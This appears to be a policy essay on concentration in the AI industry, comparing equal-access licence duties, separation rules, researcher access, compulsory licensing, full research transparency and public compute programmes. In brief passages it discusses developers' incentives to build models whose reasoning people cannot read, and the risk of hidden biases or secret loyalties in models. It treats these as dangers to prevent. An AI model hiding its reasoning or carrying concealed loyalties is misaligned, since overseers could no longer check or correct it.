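If licensing leaves only a few developers, governments can regulate how those developers treat other companies and researchers. A licence might require its holder to serve competitors on equal terms, stay out of certain markets, admit outside researchers or share its methods. Some of these duties would leave the number of developers unchanged but stop them from using their position at the frontier to take over other markets.

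Companies that build applications on someone else's model are the most exposed. They usually buy access through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one company's software use another's. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites a late-2025 estimate that Anthropic received 40 per cent of spending on such access, OpenAI 27 per cent, Google 21 per cent and Meta 8 per cent. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,840.

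### Service on equal terms

Ramzanali and Rajan want to require every developer that sells access to a model to treat similar customers alike, as telephone companies, railways and medieval English inns have had to. The developer could not discriminate unreasonably between similar customers in access, speed, price or quality, and its own applications would count as customers. It could still charge more for a faster service, and it could refuse criminals, hostile countries' AI projects and customers whose misuse creates security risks.

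They prefer a law passed by Congress because a rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would face lawsuits, antitrust cases would deal with one developer at a time, and companies have little reason to volunteer. A government that licenses developers could also make equal treatment a condition of the licence. It would need the power to fine developers as well as to revoke their licences, because closing one of five developers would hurt the customers the rule is meant to protect.

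Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran largely on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Within a month, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. A spokesperson mentioned limited capacity, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding tool, Claude Code. OpenAI's purchase fell through after Windsurf had lost this access.

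Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have prevented this. That is probably right for the weeks before any sale, but less certain afterwards. Under OpenAI's ownership, Windsurf might not have been "similarly situated" to an independent customer, because it could have given Anthropic's main competitor a close view of how Claude solves problems.

Existing antitrust law would have given Windsurf little help, for reasons that *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) explains. Under the essential-facilities doctrine, a monopolist must share a facility it has denied to competitors if they can't reasonably build their own and sharing is feasible. The Supreme Court has never adopted the doctrine. Even if it did, Anthropic could argue that it isn't a monopolist because it competes with OpenAI and Google. Customers may also be reluctant to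 sue a company they depend on.

An equal price doesn't guarantee fair competition either. Suppose a developer charges $60 per customer for access to its model, and a contract-checking tool costs another $10 per customer to run. The developer records the same $60 charge for its own tool, but no money leaves the company, so it can sell the tool for $65. A competitor that matches this price loses $5 on every customer. The US Supreme Court rejected a complaint of this kind against AT&T in 2009. A regulator could require the developer to charge at least $70 for its tool, but customers would pay more at first, and the developer would dispute the $10 estimate of running costs.

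### Separate owners

A separation rule would forbid model developers from owning applications or cloud businesses, which would remove the motive for such tactics. A white paper described on the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* page calls for a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. A separation rule is simpler to enforce than an equal-terms rule, because a regulator can check who owns a company more easily than whether a slow answer was deliberate.

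However, separation can raise prices if it leaves a monopolist at each stage. Suppose a tool attracts 100 − P customers at a price of P dollars, and the model costs $20 per customer to run. A single company that owns both the model and the tool would charge $60 and serve 40 customers. If the law splits it in two, the model company would charge the tool company $60 per customer, and the tool company would then charge $80, so only 20 customers would buy. If many tool companies compete instead, they push the price down to about $60. Separation is safest where there are plenty of competing applications, as there are for many everyday uses of AI.

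It is hard to decide which businesses to separate. A strict rule against developers owning applications would make OpenAI sell ChatGPT, its best-known product. Separating developers from cloud companies could also cut off funding for challengers. Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic, which now competes with Google's own models. A ban on such investments 10 years ago might have left fewer frontier developers today.

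Narechania and Sitaraman would hold off on separating chips from cloud computing, because the two may work better under one owner. They admit it is hard to tell a company's technical arguments for integration from its commercial reasons. In the meantime, they suggest requiring equal treatment and making it easier for customers to switch.

### Access for outside researchers

Researchers who study dangerous behaviour need better terms than ordinary customers, such as permission to retrain the model or access to a version without filters. Otherwise, the safeguards that apply to every customer block their experiments. *Model access for third parties*, a post on LessWrong, reports that cybersecurity safeguards have been a serious obstacle to research on controlling AI, including on Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

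Developers now decide who gets this access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers could favour research that suited their own priorities or threatened their business less. Even METR, which has had more access than most, had to justify its questions in advance when it prepared its Frontier Risk Report. One of its evaluators writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR could not just ask companies to describe their training in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared.

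A licence condition could shift the burden of proof from researchers to the developer. An independent body would choose qualified researchers, and the developer would have to justify each refusal or redaction to that body. Public money could pay for the computing, since the cost keeps some researchers out.

The obvious risk of sharing access is a leak. The LessWrong post argues that this risk need not grow much if far fewer outsiders than employees have access, for example a fifth as many. If every person were equally likely to leak, that would raise the risk by 20 per cent. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, so the risk of a leak will grow too.

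Researcher access does more for safety than for competition, because a university team that finds a flaw in a model still can't sell a competing one.

### Compulsory licensing

Compulsory licensing would help competitors directly by requiring a developer to let them use its model or methods for a fee that a regulator sets. The main objection is that forced sharing may weaken everyone's incentive to invest, as the Supreme Court warned in *Trinko* (2004).

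Timing makes this conflict unusually sharp in AI. Open-weight models are only about three months behind the leading ones, so most competitors that had to wait a year for a licence would have caught up without it. If they could get a licence on the day of release, the leader would lose its head start during the months when a new model earns most.

A high enough fee could restore the incentive. If a new method cost $1 billion to find and five companies used it, each could pay $200 million. But the fee must also cover failed projects. If only one such project in four succeeds, each company would have to pay $800 million, more than five times what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. A fee that MiniMax could afford would not cover the leader's costs.

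Licensing a model and licensing a method also carry different risks. If five companies hold copies of a model's weights, a thief could steal them from any of the five. A method is easier to share, but the regulator may not know what to ask for because developers keep most of their methods secret. A company could also hand over a description that leaves out the few details that make the method work.

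### Total research transparency in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* goes further than compulsory licensing by making nearly all frontier research public. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, told Rodriguez and Cox that the plan should let other companies and countries catch up, because a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible. Each frontier company would owe the public its algorithms, code, experiments and training records. In the scenario, this works as follows:

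1. Companies do research in one kind of data centre and serve customers from another. They still own both.
2. In the research centres, a closed database holds the model weights, some of the training data and a few other secrets. Nobody can look inside it, including the company's own staff.
3. A second database holds everything else, such as code and the models' written reasoning. Anyone can ask for information from it, and whatever leaves the centre becomes public.
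4. Members of the public can buy computing time in the centre and run experiments on unfinished models, with the same access as the company's researchers.
5. American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices make sure that the records are complete.

A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make a model harder to steal, and people would bid for a share of that capacity. Copying out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take nearly 12 days at the full rate, or more than three years if the thief hid it in 1 per cent of the traffic. The limit would therefore work well as long as somebody noticed a thief who used much more than 1 per cent of the traffic.

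Safety researchers would see some of customers' conversations, but the public would not. Companies would have to keep records when customers used AI for dangerous work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. Guards would carry all of those records, and some from ordinary use, to the research centres. Only models behind the frontier could run without any record, and some critics fear governments would remove even that privacy protection.

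Developers would earn much less from new methods if they had to share them. Suppose a new method is worth $10 million a day to a developer until competitors copy it. If copying takes 93 days, the method earns $930 million. If competitors can read about it immediately and need only 20 days to put it to use, it earns $200 million. Sharing would therefore make a $500 million research project to develop the method unprofitable.

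Plan A counts this as a benefit because it is meant to slow the search for better algorithms. Its example is research into models that reason in a form people can't read. Many researchers think readable reasoning makes AI safer, but each company has a reason to explore the alternative in case a competitor succeeds first. If every company could see that nobody else was trying, and would have to share any success immediately, most would have little reason to start. A commenter on *AI 2040* replies that the plan overstates this effect because it ignores the advantage of being first. In the example above, that advantage is the remaining $200 million, which is enough to pay for cheaper projects.

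Publication would also make it much harder to hide a bias or a secret loyalty in a model, since outsiders could examine how the company trained it. Governments would no longer have to rely on experts employed by the companies they regulate. But because a company could not keep its results private, it might avoid safety research that could make it look bad.

### Four options, from publication to a halt

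The AI Futures Project compares total transparency with three alternatives. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a secure area with American and Chinese auditors. They can go home, but only approved reports and finished models may leave the area. Under algorithmic security, the researchers and auditors have to stay inside and can't communicate with anyone outside. The third alternative bans AI research that needs a lot of compute.

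The project calls its estimates of how much of the leaders' algorithmic progress would leak "very rough". The table applies them to the earlier example, in which a leader's methods are three times as efficient as a follower's and the follower needs 1.2 years to close that gap alone. If a share f of the leader's progress reaches the follower immediately, the follower needs 1.2 × (1 − f) years.

| Option | Progress that leaks | Time to close a threefold gap | Reward for secret research |
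|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | 67% | 5 months | Small |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 8 months | Moderate |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 12 months | Large |
| Halt to large-scale research | None, because there is little new to leak | The leader's existing models stay ahead | Almost none |

The middle two times are probably too short for ordinary competitors, because leaks from a secure site may reach only a foreign government. The halt protects best against new dangers but does the least for competition, since companies with good models could keep selling them while nobody trained better ones.

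Total transparency poses the greatest security risk. The published methods would help covert projects, and the *AI 2040* commenter fears that people could use them to make existing open-weight models dangerous. Another objection on the same page is that publication is irreversible. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic proposed instead that only researchers with security clearances be allowed to learn about new methods. Someone replied that the American and Chinese governments would then both know of any breakthrough, and each could use it secretly.

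The project recommends total transparency on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater concern than covert projects. The effects of publishing methods depend largely on how much compute a dangerous model needs. If it needs a lot, publication is fairly safe but helps small companies less, because they still lack chips. If it needs little, publication helps both small companies and criminals. Plan A's tradable permits would slow the growth of compute but would not resolve this trade-off.

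The METR evaluator likes the idea but expects it to be very hard to achieve. The United States would have to force its most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and would itself give up much of its lead over China. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20 per cent.

A milder duty would be easier to adopt. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests that companies publish general findings on how training compute, data and model design affect capability. It argues that this would hardly change the balance between companies or countries, because most leading developers already know these findings. For the same reason, publication would do little to help followers catch the leaders, though it would help the public and governments understand what is coming.

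### The gap between internal and public models

Publishing methods doesn't give anyone a working model. Plan A's list of early policies therefore also includes a limit on how far a company's internal models can be ahead of its public ones. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* gives an example from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 but kept back another model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A company whose private model speeds up research has good reason to keep it private, and the gap may then grow.

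Suppose the law allows a gap of five points on a common test between a company's public and internal models. A company with a public model at 150 and an internal one at 160 would have to release something better or stop using its best model. If the internal model is too dangerous to release, the limit slows the company's own research. But the company might be tempted to call the model safe and release it anyway, so the limit needs an independent safety check.

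The regulator must also define internal use, because developers have to test a model before release and could describe almost any research as testing. It could exempt tests in a sealed environment but not the use of the model to write the company's code. New York's requirement to report risks from internal use would give a regulator some of the information it needs, but not a measure of the gap.

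Kokotajlo's team also suggests limits on how companies divide their compute, such as 80 per cent for customers and 20 per cent for research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025. With a total of 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a 20 per cent limit would cut the amount it uses for research from 850,000 to 340,000. A training run of 10^27 FLOP that took 45 days before the cut would take about 112 days after it. Customers would probably get cheaper service, since OpenAI would have many more chips that it could only rent out or leave idle.

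A fixed ratio of research compute to customer compute would be worst for a new laboratory with no customers. If the rule limited research to 20% of compute, a laboratory with 10,000 chips could use only 2,000 for research and would have no customers to use the other 8,000. Exempting small developers would avoid this and let companies behind the leaders catch up faster. IFP, the think tank behind the recommendations on Noahpinion, proposes intervening only after automated AI research passes a danger threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers, new applications or safety research.

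### Which refusals protect the public

Every duty to provide access needs an exception for dangerous customers, and a developer can abuse that exception. Suppose a company has one of three licences to sell a model that finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them. It also uses the model in its own service, which checks banks' systems. The table lists five applicants it might refuse.

| Applicant | Possible danger to the public | Possible business motive | What a regulator could check |
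|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer who won't prove its identity | It may be a criminal | Very little | Whether the developer's own service accepts such buyers |
| A competing security company | Its staff might misuse or leak the code | Keeping the banks as customers | Whether the developer's own staff meet the same security standards |
| A start-up that another developer may buy | The buyer might have weak security | Denying a competitor a good product | Whether access ended after a security failure or after news of the sale |
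| A researcher who wants no safeguards | The unfiltered model could leak | Avoiding bad publicity | Whether independent reviewers approved the project |
| A small hospital that has proved its identity | Very little | Saving scarce capacity for richer customers | Who received the capacity instead |

The first refusal clearly protects the public, while the last mainly protects revenue, though a company may really be short of chips. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an FTC investigation which found that a cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for chips in order to supply its partner, a large developer. Limited capacity was a real reason for this, but the company still chose which customer to favour.

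Most disputes will involve both motives. If the competing security company copied the model by training on its answers, the developer would lose money, and the copy might have no safeguards. The regulator should then ask whether conditions short of refusal would remove the danger. A ban on training with the answers, a limit on their number and regular checks might be enough. If the developer already supplies non-competing customers on such conditions, safety is a weak reason to refuse a competitor.

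Records of past decisions can help too. Suppose the developer refuses 60 of 200 applicants that compete with it and 30 of 200 similar ones that don't. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. If it instead refuses six of 20 competitors and three of 20 others, the refusal rates are the same as before, but chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups. A frontier developer may have few applicants for its most dangerous tools, so the regulator would also need to send test applications that differ only in whether the applicant competes with the developer.

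The regulator can assess each of the tool's functions separately. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a competing security company misuses the exploit-writing function and causes $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, so refusing that function for a month is reasonable if the delay costs the applicant $200,000. If misuse of a version that only looks for flaws in software owned by the applicant's clients could cause at most $100 million of damage, the expected harm at the same odds is at most $10,000, so the developer should provide that version immediately while the regulator reviews the rest.

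Existing customers need a similar rule. A developer that finds evidence of an attack should be able to cut off a dangerous function at once, provided it gives the regulator that evidence within a day or two. If it wants to cut off a customer for any other reason, it should continue service until the regulator has decided. Under this rule, Windsurf would have kept its access to Claude while Anthropic explained why a reported sale made Windsurf a security risk.

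## Public computing power and publicly owned models

A government that doesn't want to depend on a few licence holders can fund an alternative. People use "public AI" to mean at least four kinds of alternative, and each would affect the market differently.

| | What the public pays for | Example | Who might lose customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised compute | Chip-hours for researchers | The US National AI Research Resource | Hardly anyone |
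| Public model | A trained model, usually free to download | Switzerland's Apertus | Other open-weight developers |
| Public service | An assistant that people can use without buying chips | A plan by California's community colleges | Companies that sell chatbots |
| Multinational laboratory | Research and models that several states share | Only proposals so far | Frontier developers, if it succeeds |

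A state can provide one of these without the others. For example, a public service can run an open-weight model that someone else developed. A public model, however, will have few users until someone pays for the chips to run it.

### American pilots, a European tender and a Swiss model

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, began the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a two-year pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on supercomputers that the government already funds, or for services that companies contribute. NSF reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 projects and has over 25 private partners.

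NSF is now making the programme permanent. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, describes a $35 million award over five years for an operations centre in San Diego. The award pays for coordination, training and a website where researchers apply, but not for chips. It averages $7 million a year, about as much as OpenAI has committed to spend on compute every 75 minutes in 2026. In August, NSF announced another $100 million for state and regional hubs. Congress had still not authorised a full-scale NAIRR in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*.

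CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated in 2024 that the pilot's hardware was equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. The computing time set aside for AI projects came to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4. Nearly 90 per cent of the capacity was in one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to be retired that October.

Companies have since contributed more. The cloud company Voltage Park promised a million H100-hours, according to NSF. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents provide that much computing in 35 minutes. Companies can also stop contributing. A 2026 NAIRR Pilot presentation lists the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause".

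California plans to build a public computing cluster called CalCompute but has not yet done so. SB 53, the law that requires safety reports from frontier developers, also creates a consortium to design the cluster. Its 14 unpaid members have until January 1, 2027 to report on the cluster's cost, management and users, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal website. But this part of the law takes effect only when the legislature funds it, which had not happened by May 2026, according to *Primary Documents*, a web page from California Compute, a coalition that supports the project. New York moved faster with Empire AI, which an opinion article in CalMatters (2025) describes as a $400 million computing project for a group of universities.

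The European Union has more hardware and much bigger plans. Its "AI factories" give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers. The most powerful, Germany's JUPITER, has about 24,000 AI chips and is among the world's ten fastest supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). France's Alice Recoque supercomputer, planned for 2026, is now expected in 2027.

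On July 30, 2026, the EU opened bidding for up to seven AI "gigafactories", which would have more than 100,000 chips each. It hopes for over €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. But Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion is committed.

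The plan is also slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, the same month that OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas received its first chips. By December, the Texas site was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, while the Commission was still preparing its call for proposals. They estimate that a large data centre takes 42 months to start operating in Germany and 24 in the United States. On that estimate, a German gigafactory approved in January 2027 would open in mid-2030.

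Switzerland already has a public model, Apertus, which the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Anyone can download the weights and see how the developers trained it. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word fragments in the training text. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion of these, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the larger version. By Denain and Wu's formula, a run of that size costs $8–35 million on rented chips. When it came out, Apertus was well behind the best models and roughly level with the open models Meta had released in 2024.

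A Swiss telecoms company and a nonprofit offer Apertus as a service, but few governments run a chatbot for the public themselves. California's community colleges want to do something similar for students, and have asked the state for $21 million next year to build an AI network at a "fraction of the cost of commercial solutions", according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers*. That is around $10 for each of their roughly 2 million students. In the same week, the University of California, which is considering a similar network, announced another deal to give its students ChatGPT.

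### What public machines can train

The table shows how long each machine would take to train one model at 30 per cent utilisation if it did nothing else.

| | H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, 2024 | 5,000 | 11 weeks | 2 years | 21 years |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 16 days | 5 months | 4.5 years |
| One planned gigafactory | 100,000 | 4 days | 6 weeks | 13 months |
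| Half of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 850,000 | 11 hours | 5 days | 45 days |

These times are shorter than a single project should expect, because many projects share the public machines. A team with a tenth of JUPITER would need more than five months for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The gigafactory row may overstate the time needed, since each of the newest chips does the work of two or more H100s.

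Leading developers spend most of their research compute on work other than the training run, so the training run isn't the main obstacle. JUPITER could train a model as large as some that Anthropic sells, but its users wouldn't have enough compute to search for the methods that make such a model good.

Public machines can easily handle smaller jobs. JUPITER could train a model the size of Apertus in ten days, or adapt an existing open-weight model, which takes 10^22 FLOP, in under half an hour. Public machines are also big enough to test open-weight models with their safeguards removed. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes students at the University of Utah who check whether compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, stay accurate and trustworthy. A small company can use those results immediately. But researchers still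 need the developer's permission to examine a closed model, however much public compute they have.

### A laboratory for countries outside the United States and China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published at Oxford, proposes that "AI bridge powers" build frontier models together. These are countries with good researchers and some computing power, but not enough to reach the frontier alone. The memo argues that they should split the cost of training a model, which is the same however many countries share the model, and that each can pay for its own use, since that cost rises with the number of users.

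The memo starts from an estimate of $480 million for training Grok 4 and assumes that the cost of the leading run grows 2.4-fold a year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The memo warns that these projections are unreliable. They are probably too low, because the 2028 run would cost about $21 billion if costs grew 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. The projections also leave out staff and most experiments. If final runs take 10 to 23 per cent of research compute, as at OpenAI and MiniMax, a laboratory doing one $2.8 billion run in 2027 would need $12–29 billion of compute that year. CERN, the European physics laboratory that people often cite as a model, costs its members roughly $1.5 billion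 a year.

Even $29 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of the combined annual output of the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and India. The countries could afford it, though they might not agree on how to share the cost or where to put the buildings.

Feasibility depends on compute. The memo says that existing and planned chips would probably be enough to produce frontier models "in the next few years", though keeping up would take much more investment. However, its chart shows that in October 2025, known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States held 79,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Together, those 79,000 would need eight months to match Grok 4's training run. The memo also assumed that there would be five gigafactories by 2027, which is no longer realistic.

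The memo's outlook on recruiting researchers is more optimistic. According to the memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count would include someone born in France who has worked in California for 20 years, and it measures citations rather than the ability to train a frontier model. Some researchers would surely return for a good salary and an inspiring project, but the memo's suggestion that such a project "could call home a majority" is much harder to believe.

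A cheaper option is to download open-weight models and accept a lag of a few months. Abecassis and colleagues object that licences can forbid military and other uses, that running older models makes a whole economy less efficient, and that governments may stop companies from releasing the most powerful open models. The last objection is the best one, because the supply of new open models could end, particularly if safety cases become compulsory. A multinational laboratory would insure its members against this, but they would have to start paying years before they knew whether they needed it.

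The laboratory would have a few main sites and managers who could act without waiting for every member to agree. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive rights to the models in return. The memo leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. That is the most important decision for competition. If only members' companies could use the models, the laboratory would be another closed developer. If it took 5 per cent of a market that five firms had shared equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would fall from 2,000 to 1,830. If it published the weights, start-ups everywhere could build on them, but it would first have to show that the models were safe whoever used them.

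*AI Preparedness*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, also proposes a "CERN for AI" with enough compute to train frontier models and study their safety. It treats this as a long-term goal that depends on other reforms, such as special zones where companies can build data centres quickly. It warns that carrying out only part of its programme could leave Europe with scattered projects too weak to compete. By contrast, Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a laboratory that never reached the frontier would leave behind trained staff and useful data. The staff and data would keep their value, but a general model released a year late would have to compete with better ones that anyone could download for free.

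CERN shows that governments can share an expensive machine for decades, but it is a misleading precedent for a public AI laboratory in two ways. No company was competing with CERN to find new particles, and CERN's largest machine took 14 years from approval to first use, a schedule that would make an AI laboratory useless.

The laboratory would also need American chips, as stated in the memo's notes. Its members would depend less on American models, but the US government could still stop the project by refusing export licences.

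### Konwinski's research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, made a related proposal in July 2026. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he argues that safety concerns are creating a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may do advanced research. His example is an Anthropic policy of quietly giving worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

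In the essay, Konwinski asks universities, companies, governments and donors to build a research commons with frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. He admits the commons would not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes scarcity would push researchers towards new designs and safety methods that those companies overlook. DeepSeek's success with fewer chips offers some support for this, although DeepSeek could also learn from the leading companies' published work and models.

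Konwinski's best argument is that aviation and medicine became safer because outsiders could find mistakes and challenge experts. A researcher who has to join a secretive company to see its models can't easily do that. This is a good reason to widen access to models and chips, but it doesn't require publishing dangerous weights.

The comparison with the internet is weaker because anyone could adopt the internet's open protocols at little cost, whereas a published training method is of limited use without chips. A commons with limited chips would still need a committee to decide who gets them, so researchers would need the committee's permission. They would also need the companies' permission to use the best models, unless a licence condition made access compulsory.

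### Rivals, or customers for chipmakers

The entry model used earlier for compliance costs also works for subsidies. If a public programme gives every firm compute worth S, each firm's fixed cost falls from F to F − S, and n + 1, where n is the number of firms, is multiplied by √(F / (F − S)). Suppose the grant is worth $5 million and the market starts with nine firms. If each firm's fixed cost is $20 million, the factor is √(20/15), or about 1.15, and the market has room for about 10.5 firms. If it is $1 billion, the market has room for about 9.03.

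Public compute on today's scale can support more developers of specialised tools, but it does almost nothing for competition at the frontier. It can also offset the harm that regulation does to competition. If a safety law costs each small developer $5 million, granting each one $5 million of compute keeps the number of firms the same.

NAIRR affects companies indirectly, because its users are researchers and educators. An official of the operations centre told Bruch that such research leads to start-ups. This is plausible, but NSF's figures cover projects and people rather than companies. Europe's AI factories may do more for competition because start-ups can use them directly.

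Much of the money goes to chip suppliers in either case. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that computing equipment accounts for the large majority of a data centre's capital cost. If that share were 70 per cent, chip and server makers would receive €21 billion of the €30 billion for gigafactories. Stan notes that the chips are American. Public compute could therefore make the market for models less concentrated while adding to the sales of the company that dominates the market for chips. This doesn't prove that the programme fails, because every new developer has to buy or rent chips.

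Who owns the chips matters more than how many there are. Private investors would put up two-thirds of the money for the gigafactories and would want to rent them to whoever pays most, which could be OpenAI. The other third is public money, which could instead buy a guaranteed share of chip time for universities and new companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would rather not subsidise such a lucrative industry at all, and advise governments to speed up permits and grid connections instead. That would probably get more chips into Europe for less public money, but American companies might own most of them.

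Donated services raise a similar problem. OpenAI and Anthropic provide models through NAIRR, and a scientist who builds a project on free access to Claude is likely to become a paying customer when the allowance runs out. The programme can therefore widen access and still strengthen the companies it was meant to offset.

### When the state needs its own licence

A public developer's model is as dangerous, and as attractive to thieves, as a private one with the same abilities. There is no good safety reason to exempt it from licensing, but thresholds written for companies could exempt it by accident. A public laboratory that trained with 10^27 FLOP and gave its models away would have no revenue, so even if California's law applied to it, it would not have the duties the law places on developers with over $500 million of revenue. A threshold based on research spending would include the laboratory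 if the law also covered public bodies.

Compute limits could block even small public models. Apertus needs no training licence under ControlAI's plan, which requires one only from 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban a new model trained with as much compute as Apertus, because the treaty's limit is 10^24 FLOP.

Making sure that the state judges its own project fairly is harder. Ministers who have spent $3 billion on a model will not want a regulator to declare it unsafe. They may also want the regulator to review private competitors' models slowly, since every month of delay gives the public model more users. The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear energy and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to different agencies.

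Putting the public laboratory and the regulator in separate agencies helps, but the same government still appoints the people who run both. Favouritism would be easier to see if the regulator published how long it took to decide every application and what conditions it imposed. If the public laboratory got its licence in two months and comparable private developers waited five, the regulator should have to explain why. Another country's regulator could also examine the public model. It would have less reason to protect the project, but it might be too harsh if its country has frontier companies of its own.

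Shared ownership reduces each country's conflict of interest but does not remove it. A government with a 5 per cent stake in a multinational laboratory would lose less than a sole owner if the laboratory were refused a licence. But if all the members formed a joint licensing body, it would be deciding whether to license a laboratory that its members wholly owned.

When a state can build models, its experts depend less on what companies tell them. CFG argues that Europe needs the technical ability to evaluate frontier systems independently. A regulator could get much of this benefit by owning chips for testing developers' models, without selling a model of its own.

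### The case for narrow tools

Matching the leading general models is the most expensive way to widen access. The Oxford memo projects that a single leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027. A government could instead spend that money on 280 specialised projects at $10 million each. If only one in ten produced a useful tool, the government would have 28 tools, and most would stay useful after the next general model came out.

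A tool such as a protein-structure model can cost less than $60,000 to train. NAIRR gave 5,000 hours on a university supercomputer to the laboratory of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on designing proteins. If those are hours on single chips, the same time on rented H100s would cost at most $15,000.

Data can cost far more than chips. AlphaFold was trained on a public database of protein structures that scientists had been filling since 1971. Where no such database exists, a public programme would have to create one, but it could then let every developer use it. NSF's new operations centre is meant to connect researchers with scientific data as well as computers, and the data may help small developers more than the centre's modest supply of chips. The US Energy Department is spending on a larger scale. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun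 For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports on the department's programme to speed up science with AI.

Developers would also need no permission to train most narrow tools under Aguirre's tiers. But a protein model can't help a small company write contracts or software, and many people want a general assistant most. A public service could give them one cheaply by running an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier, but only while somebody keeps publishing good models. As a precaution, a government could pay a small team to train a model like Apertus every year. A budget of $8–35 million per run, plus salaries and experiments, would be too small to keep up with the leading developers, but the country would still have people who knew how to train a model if others stopped publishing theirs.
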